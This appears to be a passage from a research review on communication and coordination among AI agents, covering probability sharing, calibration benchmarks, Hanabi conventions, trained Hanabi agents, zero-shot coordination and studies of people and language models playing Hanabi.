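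A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the data for 30 computing tasks among teams of 2 to 100 agents, using three open models. Some tasks only require combining simple results, such as finding the largest number anyone holds. On these, an average of 88% of the best model's agents came close to the right answer, but every agent was right in only 62% of runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents gathered the information and failed to integrate it. They infer this from the answers and did not check which facts reached which agent. The same gap could appear if one agent never received a crucial message.

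### Passing probabilities back and forth

Probability reports look like a poor choice in the connector case, but *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, by Shi, Hussing and colleagues, argues for them by comparing them with an even shorter message, the action an agent currently prefers. Two agents may prefer the same action for different reasons or with very different confidence, and a message that gives only the action hides this.

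Their mathematical example is a chain of evidence divided between two agents, Alice and Bob. In the three-bit version, Alice knows b₁ and b₃ and Bob knows b₂. Each bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agents have to answer a yes-or-no question, and the probability that the answer is yes is

p = 0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃

Suppose that b₁ = +1, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1. Alice speaks first. She doesn't know b₂, so the last two terms average to zero for her, and she reports 0.70. Bob would have heard 0.30 if b₁ were −1, so he knows that it is +1. His own bit is −1, so he subtracts 0.15 and reports 0.55. Alice was expecting either 0.85 or 0.55, so she can infer b₂ from his report without seeing it. She then includes the last term and reaches 0.45, so the best answer is "no".

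If they may exchange only their preferred answers, Alice starts with "yes", and Bob again works out that b₁ is +1. His probability is now 0.85 or 0.55, depending on his bit, but he says "yes" in both cases. Alice therefore learns nothing and stays at 0.70, and further rounds change nothing. The possible cases with b₁ = +1 are as follows (those with b₁ = −1 are mirror images).

| b₂ | b₃ | Alice's first report | Bob's report | Alice's second report | Answer from probabilities | Answer from actions |
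|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| +1 | −1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| −1 | +1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | no | yes |
| −1 | −1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 | yes | yes |

Agents who exchange actions therefore end a quarter of the time on a choice that differs from the best one given all the evidence. In these cases the best choice is correct only 55% of the time, so exchanging actions instead of probabilities lowers average accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, from 72.5% to 70%.

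### When the numbers are biased

Alice could decode Bob's report only because it was exactly right. Suppose Bob leans towards Alice's last report, adding to his own report 80% of the distance between hers and 0.5. He should report 0.55 but reports 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.71. Alice expects either 0.85 or 0.55, and 0.71 is closer to 0.85, so she concludes that b₂ is +1. With b₃ = +1, she ends up at 0.95, although the evidence supports 0.45.

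An agent's probabilities are calibrated if the events to which it gives 70% happen 70% of the time. A partner needs a stricter condition, conversation calibration, which *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) introduced. It requires the agent's reports to remain accurate even when we group the cases by the message the agent had just received. Bob could be accurate on average and still fail this test if he reports too high after Alice's high reports and too low after her low ones.

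Calibration varies a great deal between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and measured the squared gap between their stated confidence and the result. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester at 0.105. Five scored worse than the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it does not measure calibration alone.

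Badly calibrated estimates can still be informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of resolving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. Still, if we pick at random one conjecture that it resolved and one that it didn't, there is a 71% chance that it gave the resolved one the higher probability (counting ties as half). The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, which probably made the overconfidence look worse. A partner who took the estimates literally would greatly overestimate the model's chances, but one who knew about the bias could still use the ranking.

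Shi and colleagues use the same idea to repair messages. They train a small network on past conversations whose right answers are known. Given an agent's raw report and the partner's previous message, the network outputs the probability that this combination has usually corresponded to. In the chain example this recovers the exact probability as long as different beliefs still lead to different reports, so it would not work if Bob reported 0.71 every time.

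### Probabilities in a maze

To test this outside algebra, Shi and colleagues used a maze task from an earlier study of language-model pairs. Each agent sees half the cells of a six-by-six maze, and together they see all of it. They exchange messages for four rounds before each move, and one wrong move ends the attempt.

The first players were small neural networks trained on the task from scratch. Those that exchanged probabilities solved more mazes with each round, while those that exchanged actions did not. When the experimenters made the probabilities overconfident and biased them towards the partner's last report, success fell from round to round. A correction based on both the current and the previous message restored nearly all of the lost success. This is fairly direct evidence that calibration matters, because the experimenters changed the bias while keeping the task the same.

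Results were weaker with four general-purpose models from OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4. For three of them, stated probabilities worked no better than actions, and for GPT-4.1-mini they helped only slightly. The probabilities did not reflect the models' real uncertainty well enough for a partner to use. Correcting them at least doubled every model's success rate, but the rates were still far below those of the trained networks.

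Some of that gain had little to do with pooling evidence. The mazes run from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues checked this with a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with 50% down and 50% right. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rule did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better after several rounds, but the test used only 30 mazes, so this is weak evidence of a real difference.

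Sending more text did not help either. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes when each agent received its partner's full response, even though GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when given the whole maze. This looks like another failure to use the information received, but the prompt also included an instruction to hurry, which may have made the models less likely to work through a long message.

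### When a probability is enough

Honest probabilities pool all the evidence in the chain example but lose all of it in the connector example. The chain becomes the connector task when it has two bits, a first weight of 0 and a second weight of 0.5, because the answer is then yes exactly when the bits match. Alice's first report is 0.5 whichever bit she holds, so Bob learns nothing from it. The proof for the chain excludes this case by requiring different sequences of evidence to produce different numbers.

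If the first weight were 0.001, Alice would report 0.501 or 0.499, and Bob could infer her bit. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that two ideal reasoners who exchange exact probabilities almost always reach the conclusion they would have reached by sharing their evidence, so failures like the connector case are rare. But the probabilities must be exact. If Alice rounds to the nearest percent, both reports become 50% and the failure returns. An extra decimal place would fix this, but only by serving as a code for the connector type, and the word "round" would be easier for Bob to understand.

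*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a more robust condition. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if learning one is worth less to somebody who already has the other, as with two copies of the same reading, and complements if it is worth more. The evidence in the connector case is complementary, because learning what was ordered reduces the expected squared error by 0.25 for somebody who knows what arrived and by nothing for somebody who doesn't. The paper proves that if evidence is substitutable throughout a conversation, ideal reasoners who come to agree closely will also be close to the answer they would get from pooling everything. Without that condition, they can agree and still be far from that answer, as when the two connector agents agree on 50% before either has sent a message.

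Substitutability is enough for this guarantee, but sharing probabilities can work without it. In the chain example, Bob's bit is useless to anyone who doesn't know Alice's first bit, so their evidence is complementary, yet they can still pool it by sharing exact probabilities. Pooling is more fragile in this case, as Bob's report of 0.71 showed.

Calibrated probabilities are therefore a good choice for a team with a small message budget when each agent's evidence bears on the answer by itself, as the sensor readings do. When facts matter mainly in combination, agents do better to send the facts or ask for the one they need. A real sender may not be able to tell which situation it is in, since that depends on what its partner knows. Chu and Shen's agents had an easier job because they knew the rules that generated each case and chose facts from a numbered list, and software then copied those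 facts without error.

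## Hanabi: rules, hints and trained players

Chu and Shen's agents could send almost any message that fitted the budget. Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, has stricter rules, which limit both how often players may communicate and what they may literally say. The game won Germany's game of the year prize in 2013, and Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a test problem for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019).

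The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The players work together to build one stack per colour, starting with the 1 and ending with the 5. They hold their cards facing outward, so each player sees every hand except their own. A hand has five cards in games with two or three players and four cards in larger games. The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

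- **Hint:** The player spends a token and points out all of one teammate's cards of a chosen colour or rank, as in "your first and third cards are red". At least one card must match.
- **Discard:** The player throws a card away face up, draws a new one and recovers a token. The team can never have more than eight.
- **Play:** The player puts down a card, perhaps without knowing what it is. If it is the next card for its colour, it joins the stack. If not, the team loses the card and a life. The player draws a new card in either case.

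Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when everyone has had one more turn after somebody draws the last card. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, so the maximum is 25. A team that loses its third life scores 0, although some researchers let it keep its points.

### One score and a small public channel

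Hanabi rules out several rival explanations for a team's failure. Everyone shares one score, so players have no conflict of interest. Hints are public and always arrive, so lost messages cannot be the cause. Each player sees every hand except their own, so the team has distributed knowledge of every card held. Only the order of the deck is unknown to everyone.

The main obstacle is the limit on hints. Two players can give at most 29 hints on the way to a perfect score: the 8 they start with, 17 from discards and 4 from completed stacks. By the same count, five players can give at most 22, because more of the spare cards are still in their hands when the deck runs out. Naming the colour and rank of 25 cards one at a time would take 50 hints. A hint can cover several cards, but Bard and colleagues point out that literal hints still can't fully identify every card the team needs to play.

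All three coordination failures can occur in Hanabi. If Alice sees that Bob is about to discard the last green 4 and doesn't warn him, she has withheld information. If she counts on him to play a card he knows nothing about, she has ignored a partner constraint. If she tells him about his 5s when he needed to know which card to play now, she has sent a misrouted message.

### What a hint can mean

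Players get around the budget with conventions, which are agreed or learned rules that give a signal or action a meaning beyond its literal content. Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed that a hint about a newly drawn card means "play it". Nobody has played a red card yet, Bob has just drawn a red 1, and Alice tells him that his newest card is red. If Bob can see no other red cards, his card could be any of the ten in the deck. Three of those ten are 1s, so the literal hint gives him a 30% chance that the card is playable. The convention raises this to 100%, so Bob plays the card without being told its rank.

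The convention also rules out some useful hints. If Bob draws the red 5 early in the game, Alice can't point it out to protect it, because he would play it and the team would lose both a life and its only red 5. Bob can also learn from the hints Alice doesn't give. If she has a token to spare and does something else, he can infer that his newest card is probably not playable. The meaning of a hint therefore depends on what Alice would have done in every other situation, so changing her rule for one situation changes what her hints mean in others.

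People can sometimes work out such meanings without an agreement. Bard and colleagues describe a move called the finesse. Suppose the white stack has reached 1 and the red stack is empty. Alice tells Carol that one of her cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which nobody can play yet, but Carol will assume it is the white 2 and play it. Bob, whose turn comes before Carol's, sees that she is about to make a mistake. He infers that Alice would only give this hint if he held the red 1, probably as his newest card. He plays it, Carol can then play her red 2, and the team has played two cards using one hint token. If Bob doesn't reason about what Carol will wrongly believe, the plan fails and the team loses a life.

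### Four recommendations in one hint

Cox, De Silva and colleagues devised a much more efficient convention for five players in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015). It comes from a puzzle in which five people wear red or blue hats, see every hat but their own, and guess their own colours in turn. The first person says "blue" on seeing an odd number of blue hats and "red" otherwise. This guess is right only half the time, but it lets everyone else work out their own colour. For example, if the second person hears "blue" and sees two blue hats on the remaining three people, their own hat must be blue.

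In Hanabi, a recommended action replaces the hat colour. The numbers 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard your first, second, third or fourth card". A fixed list of priorities determines the number for each hand. A playable 5 comes first, then the playable card of lowest rank, then a card that duplicates one already on a stack, and then the highest card that the team can do without. Everyone except the holder can see the hand and compute its number.

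Suppose it is Alice's turn and the numbers for the other four hands are 3, 6, 1 and 5. They add up to 15, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8, so Alice sends 7. Each of the others subtracts from 7 the three of these numbers they can see, then adds 8 until the result is between 0 and 7.

| Player | Numbers the player sees | Calculation | Result | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 6, 1, 5 | 7 − 12 = −5 | 3 | Play fourth card |
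| Carol | 3, 1, 5 | 7 − 9 = −2 | 6 | Discard third card |
| Dave | 3, 6, 5 | 7 − 14 = −7 | 1 | Play second card |
| Erin | 3, 6, 1 | 7 − 10 = −3 | 5 | Discard second card |

Alice can't say "seven", so she encodes it in her choice of hint. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player on her left stands for 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a colour hint to the same players stands for 4, 5, 6 or 7. To send 7, she tells Erin, the fourth player, about any colour in Erin's hand. Every hand contains at least one colour and one rank, so all eight signals are always available.

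A hint chosen from eight signals carries three bits, yet four players can each learn a three-bit number from it, because each already knows the other three players' numbers and needs the hint only to work out their own.

The recommendations can go out of date. If Carol and Dave both hold a red 2 when it is the next red card needed, Alice's hint tells both to play it, and Dave's attempt fails. Alice can foresee this but cannot warn them within the code. To reduce such errors, Cox and colleagues have a player follow a recommendation to play only if teammates have played no cards since the hint, or if they have played one and the team has made fewer than two errors. In a million simulated games, teams often made two errors but never a third, and they averaged 23.00 points.

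A second version of the strategy sends facts instead of recommended actions. Each hint concerns the card in each hand that is most likely to be playable, given what everybody knows. The players divide the card's remaining possible identities into eight groups, and the number tells the holder which group the card is in. In one example, 16 identities remain, including three 1s that the team no longer needs. These three form one group, six of the others get a group each, and the last seven share a group. A second hint about the same card identifies it, unless it is useless. This version averaged 24.68 points and got a perfect score in 76% of games.

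Cox and colleagues also ran a full-information condition, in which players looked at their own cards and followed the same rules for choosing moves. These players averaged 24.87, so hiding the cards lowered the team's average by only 0.19 points. No strategy can average 25, because some shuffles make a perfect score impossible (all fifteen 1s might be at the bottom of the deck). But better rules for choosing moves can beat 24.87. WTFWThat, a later bot built on the same idea, averaged 24.89 with hidden cards in the tests that Bard and colleagues report. Jeff Wu wrote the bot, according to *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018).

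### Public beliefs

Cox and Wu wrote their conventions by hand. Other researchers wanted agents to find their own by trial and error in self-play, where they play with copies of themselves or with partners trained alongside them. This is difficult because, as in the lamp example, a hidden meaning helps only if senders and receivers adopt it together. Bard and colleagues trained an agent called Rainbow on 100 million turns, and it averaged 20.64 with two players. Another agent trained on 20 billion turns reached 22.73, just below the 22.99 of SmartBot, a hand-written program.

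The Bayesian Action Decoder (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) was the first trained agent to beat the hand-written ones. To interpret a move by Alice, Bob has to consider what she believed, which depends on what she thought he believed, and so on. The decoder avoids this regress by using a public belief, a set of probabilities for the hidden cards based only on what everyone has seen. All players can calculate it separately and get the same answer.

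Each turn has three steps:

1. A neural network that all players share looks at the public belief and chooses a rule. The rule gives an action for every hand that the acting player might see.
2. The acting player looks at the partner's actual hand and takes the action that the rule gives for it.
3. All players remove from the public belief every hand for which the rule would have given a different action.

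Suppose the rule is "hint red if your partner's newest card is playable, and otherwise discard". When Alice hints red, the public belief that Bob's newest card is playable rises to 100%. This works only if Bob knows which rule is in force, even during training, when the agents try out rules at random. The agents share a random seed so that they all draw the same rule. Two players can start with about 6.2 × 10¹³ combinations of hands, so the program doesn't list them all. It keeps separate probabilities for each card and estimates the third step from a sample of hands.

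The agent averaged 24.17 points with two players, or 23.92 if teams that lose all three lives score 0. One of its conventions resembled the agreement between Alice and Bob. A hint of red or yellow meant that the partner's newest card was playable, and the partner played it next in more than 80% of cases. Foerster and colleagues found that the public belief, which took such conventions into account, left about 40% less uncertainty about the cards than the literal hints and card counts did.

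### Random moves blur signals

Agents that learn by trial and error have to make some random moves, which makes their signals harder to read. Suppose that an agent has 20 possible moves and picks one at random 10% of the time. Otherwise it gives a particular hint only in a situation that arises on 1% of turns. In that situation it gives the hint with probability 0.9 + 0.1/20 = 0.905, and in any other with probability 0.1/20 = 0.005. When a partner sees the hint, the probability that the situation has arisen is therefore

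(0.01 × 0.905) / (0.01 × 0.905 + 0.99 × 0.005) = 0.65

Without random moves it would be 1. The Bayesian Action Decoder avoids the problem by choosing randomly among rules that everyone knows. Hu and Foerster (2019) introduced an easier method in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. During training, each agent shows its teammates both the move it makes and the move it would have made without randomness. Teammates can learn what the intended move signals, while the agent can still try other moves. After training, the agents stop moving at random, so the two moves are always the same and the players need no extra channel.

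Hu and Foerster's best agent averaged 24.08 with two players, but most of its lead over Rainbow came from better general training methods, not the extra information. Across 13 training runs, agents averaged 23.87 with the information and 23.83 without it. It helped more with five players, raising the average from 21.18 to 22.06.

### Search at play time

A trained network can choose a move almost instantly, but it often plays better if a program first simulates what might follow. In 2020 Adam Lerer and colleagues added a search program called SPARTA to an agent trained with the Simplified Action Decoder. In *Learned Belief Search* (2021), Hu, Lerer and colleagues call this combination the best self-play system of its time.

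*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a more recent system that uses search. One network chooses moves, and a second, trained to guess hidden cards, generates hands that the player might be holding. The program tries every legal move with each of these hands and plays each game to the end, using the first network for all later moves. It simulates about 10,000 games per decision, then shifts the first network's choice towards the moves that scored best. Because the first network also supplies the partners' replies, the search mostly improves play within the conventions that the agents have already learned.

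Searching for new conventions during a game is much harder. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that, with SPARTA, looking one move ahead for each of two players would mean comparing about 20²⁰ joint policies. The paper's method instead briefly retrains the network during play. With Ataraxos, each additional player who searches raises the team's score. In five-player games, the average was 23.49 when nobody searched, 24.01 when one player did and 24.41 when all five did. The share of perfect games rose from 27% to 58%.

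### Scores by number of players

Search is no longer necessary to reach 24 points. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues used a standard training method to produce agents that scored more than 24 for every number of players. The table gives average self-play scores. The scores for WTFWThat with search come from *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022).

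| Player | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| Bayesian Action Decoder | 23.92 | – | – | – |
| Simplified Action Decoder, best version | 24.08 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| Forkel and colleagues, no search | 24.51 | 24.76 | 24.59 | 24.09 |
| Ataraxos, all players searching | **24.65** | **24.86** | 24.85 | 24.41 |
| WTFWThat, no search | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
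| WTFWThat with search | – | 24.83 | **24.96** | **24.94** |

Sokota and colleagues report a new record for every number of players, but they compare Ataraxos only with other trained agents. Hat guessing with search still has the highest scores for four and five players. It does badly with two players because each hint then has only one recipient, which removes the code's main advantage.

Hu and Foerster suggest that trained agents may miss such codes because they don't explicitly search among possible conventions. Hat guessing would be especially hard to find through small changes, because a team probably does worse if one player starts sending sums while the others still read hints literally.

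These scores show that players who can't see their own cards and have only a few dozen hints can do about as well as the players in Cox and colleagues' full-information condition. If another team does much worse under the same rules, the limit on hints can't be the only cause, because a better strategy exists within that limit.

The players in all of these teams, however, had settled their conventions before the first deal. Wu wrote his into the program, and the trained agents developed theirs by playing millions of games with copies of themselves. A newcomer could not learn from the rules of Hanabi that "red" means "play your newest card" or that a colour hint to Erin stands for 7. The best language models that Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* averaged only about 15 to 18 points. When Forkel and colleagues paired agents from separate runs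 of one training method, the two-player average fell from 24.51 to 15.45.

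## Hanabi with unfamiliar partners, people and language models

Hanabi agents that play well with copies of themselves can fail almost completely with separately trained partners. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues tested twelve agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, using four slightly different network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves (self-play) but 2.52 when paired with each other (cross-play). In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

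Self-play training starts from random behaviour, and if a red hint happens to come before a successful play a few times, the team learns to repeat the pattern. Another training run may learn the same pattern with blue hints. Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so both conventions earn the same score, and self-play gives an agent no reason to prefer the one that an unfamiliar partner would choose.

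### Two signals for one animal

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) reduce the problem to a small game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and a wall hides the animal from Bob. She can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, remove the wall for a loss of 5 points, or quit for a gain of 1. If she doesn't quit, Bob either guesses the animal, which earns the team 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or quits for a gain of 0.5.

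The conventions "on means cat" and "on means dog" each earn a perfect 10 points when both partners use the same one. Ten self-play runs split between the two. When partners came from different runs, they earned 10 points in about half the matches and lost 10 in the others, averaging near zero. Removing the wall would have earned 5 points with any sensible partner, because it carries a 5-point penalty.

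Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination. Designers who build agents separately may agree on a general training method beforehand, but not on conventions for a particular game. With Other-Play, one such method, a coin toss before each training game of Cat & Dog would decide whether to swap the labels "cat" and "dog" in everything Bob sees and does. If the pair has learned "on means cat", a Bob with swapped labels reads the light as "dog". The convention then earns 10 in half the games and loses 10 in the rest, an average of 0. The pair therefore learns to remove the wall, which still earns 5 because Bob sees the animal and his labels for seeing and guessing change together.

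The same logic can favour an option that looks worse. Suppose two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. If each player picks one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play chooses the tenth lever because it is the only one the players can tell apart from the others.

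In Hanabi, Other-Play shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player in every training game. This prevents agents from learning conventions that depend on a specific colour, such as "red means play your newest card". They can still learn conventions that treat all colours alike, and one agent learned "any colour hint means play your fifth card". The method also doesn't prevent conventions about ranks, because a 1 and a 5 have different roles in the game.

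Off-belief learning goes further and removes the hidden meanings themselves. At its first level, an agent interprets every past move as if a player had chosen it at random, but expects its partner to play well from now on. A random Alice would switch on the light as often for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from the light. His guess would average 0 points, so he would quit for 0.5. Alice can foresee this, and that Bob will guess correctly if he sees the animal, so she removes the wall. If she had expected his future moves to be random too, she would have quit for 1 point.

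In Hanabi, a green hint at this level means only that the card is green. The resulting agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level 1 player, so it can infer that a partner probably chose a hint because it was useful. Each further level builds on the one below. In theory, separate training runs should all reach the same policy, since each level starts from the same beliefs in every run.

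The table gives average scores for two-player games, and a team that loses all three lives scores 0. One of the unfamiliar partners is a bot that researchers trained to favour colour hints, and the other imitates how people played in games from an online platform.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the colour-hint bot | With the human-imitating bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
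| Other-Play | **24.14** | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | **23.76** | **21.78** | **16.76** |

At the first off-belief level, a pair can score nearly 21 points without any conventions. Other-Play agents do well with each other but badly with the colour-hint bot, because they tend to use rank hints to indicate which card to play. Good cross-play within one method is therefore weak evidence that an agent can work with strangers in general.

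Cross-play scores also depend on which agents the researchers pair. In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022), a different set of agents averaged 6.26 after training with the Simplified Action Decoder and 16.88 after Other-Play. Training agents to predict which of their cards are playable can also help. In the 2020 experiments, agents trained this way scored 17.65 in cross-play, compared with 15.32 for agents trained with shuffled colours and 2.52 for agents with neither change. Agents with both changes scored 22.07.

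Most cross-play tests pair agents from repeated runs of the same code, whereas developers who were really strangers would each write their own. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters by training Other-Play agents with 22 variants of the code. They kept the 11 variants whose agents played competently. Partners from the same variant averaged 4.89 points and partners from different variants 4.85, so testing with repeated runs of the same code looks reasonable. The test used Yokai, another cooperative game, and one training algorithm, and no outside team wrote any of the variants.

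### People as partners

In an early test with people, Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games. Teams with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. Teams kept their points after losing, so both averages would be lower under the table's rule. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 points for pairs of people on the website hanab.live.

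Human partners care about more than the score. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 adults play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, the hand-written program from the previous section, without telling them which was which. The researchers expected the Other-Play agent to score higher and be preferred, because its training was designed for unfamiliar partners. They found no significant difference in score, though a study with 29 participants could easily have missed a modest one. Participants clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure. According to MIT Hong Kong Innovation Node's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, people found the Other-Play agent unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well.

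A larger study by the same group suggests that people disliked the Other-Play agent rather than trained agents in general. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play four games with each of two bots. Agents trained with off-belief learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings, above the hand-written bots. SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar ratings, which the paper describes as consistent with the 2021 result, although participants in 2021 had clearly preferred SmartBot.

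The team's score correlated only weakly (0.20) with how people rated a bot, once the researchers excluded a bot that moved at random. Obvious blunders seem to have mattered more than their frequency would suggest. Participants could press a button when a bot's move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after a bot played a card, the bot already had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable. The paper also estimates that a one-percentage-point rise in discards of known playable cards goes with a 9-point drop on a 35-point teamwork scale. That estimate is less reliable than it sounds, because only the random bot made this mistake on more than about 0.5% of moves.

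Because studies like these are slow and expensive, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) replaces human partners with bots trained on a large collection of human games. Entrants receive 3,079 of the games (1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three) and register in advance to play 1,000 evaluation games with the bots. The bots stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train against them. In an optional second task, entrants predict people's moves in unreleased games.

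All the human games follow the H-group conventions, a published set of strategies that players on hanab.live use. The organisers argue that this still leaves room for varied play, but a high score would show that an agent works with people who know those conventions. An agent that expects H-group signals might misread partners who don't know them, such as the board game club and many of the participants in the 2025 study.

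### Seventeen language models

Language models' training text probably includes some discussion of Hanabi strategy, and the models do not develop private codes over millions of games with copies of themselves. Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 of them in teams of two to five players, each made up of separate copies of one model, and used the same ten shuffles for each team size. The models that reason at length before answering were o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Medium 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have overtaken all of them, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models could achieve.

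The experiment used three prompts:

- **Minimal state ("Watson"):** The model sees the tokens, the discards, its partners' cards and what hints have directly told each player.
- **Supplied deductions ("Sherlock"):** The game software also lists every colour and rank that each card could still have, given the hints so far. The prompt adds strategy advice and tells the model to calculate probabilities.
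- **Self-tracked memory ("Mycroft"):** The software supplies no such lists and does not say what partners know. The model writes its own notes on what everyone knows and receives them back on its next turn.

Even the minimal prompt includes what partners know about their own cards. When Ramesh and colleagues left this information out, models wasted hint tokens telling partners what they already knew, a form of misrouted message.

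With the minimal prompt, reasoning models generally averaged above 13 points and non-reasoning models below 10. Supplying deductions raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini by about 2.7 points on average, but o4-mini's by only 0.6. It lowered the scores of every non-reasoning model except Mistral Medium 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell by 4.1 points. When the models had to keep their own notes, they scored lower than with supplied deductions, by 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and about 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping track of who knows what was evidently a large part of the difficulty.

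When given deductions, the best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, depending on the number of players. Experienced people score about 18 to 23, judging by 80,699 games logged on the hobby site BoardGameGeek, so these models roughly matched the bottom quarter of human results. They also scored below R3D2, an agent that Sudhakar and colleagues trained in 2025 to read the game as text and play with any number of partners. R3D2 scores at least 20 in self-play with two to four players and about 18 with five.

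The language-model teams kept their points when they lost their third life, so their averages are higher than they would be under the table's rule. None of the three prompts let models see their own cards, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from poor coordination and how much from poor play. Some of it certainly came from poor play. In one game, a model put a green 5 on a stack that had only reached 2 and argued that this would add three points.

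DeepSeek-R1 scored only 6 points out of 25 with two players on another benchmark, SPIN-Bench, but 14.2 when Ramesh and colleagues tested it with a simple prompt. They blame unstable testing for the gap and note that SPIN-Bench doesn't report how many games or which shuffles it used. They say SPIN-Bench also lets teams keep their points when they lose, so the rule for lost games can't explain the difference. Formatting may also have contributed, since DeepSeek models sometimes gave answers that the game software couldn't read, and Ramesh and colleagues had to keep calling models until they got a valid move.

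*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also reports lower scores. The best of its 14 models, again DeepSeek-R1, scored 30 out of 100 with five players, or 7.5 out of 25. Scores for a single model vary so much that a Hanabi score is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt and test procedure.

Liang and colleagues also asked the player giving a hint to state its purpose and predict how the recipient would read it, and asked the recipient what it thought the purpose was. Another language model judged how well these statements matched. Across models, the game score correlated more strongly with skill at reading a hint's purpose (0.76) than with skill at predicting the partner's reading (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that reading a partner correctly matters more. But the correlations don't establish this, because stronger models are probably better at both skills and at the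 game, and a prediction can fail because the partner reads the hint badly.

### Mixed teams and a trained small model

Language models from different companies may play Hanabi together better than separately trained Hanabi agents do. Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini in teams of o4-mini players, using the self-tracked prompt. Teams of Grok-3-mini alone averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams fell in between. In five-player games, replacing one of the o4-mini players with Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points. By contrast, two Simplified Action Decoder agents that each scored 24 alone averaged less than 3 together. This is probably because the language models rely more on literal hints and familiar strategies, so they have fewer private signals for a partner to misread. However, the evidence covers only one pair of models, and their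 scores of about 11 and 15 had less room to fall.

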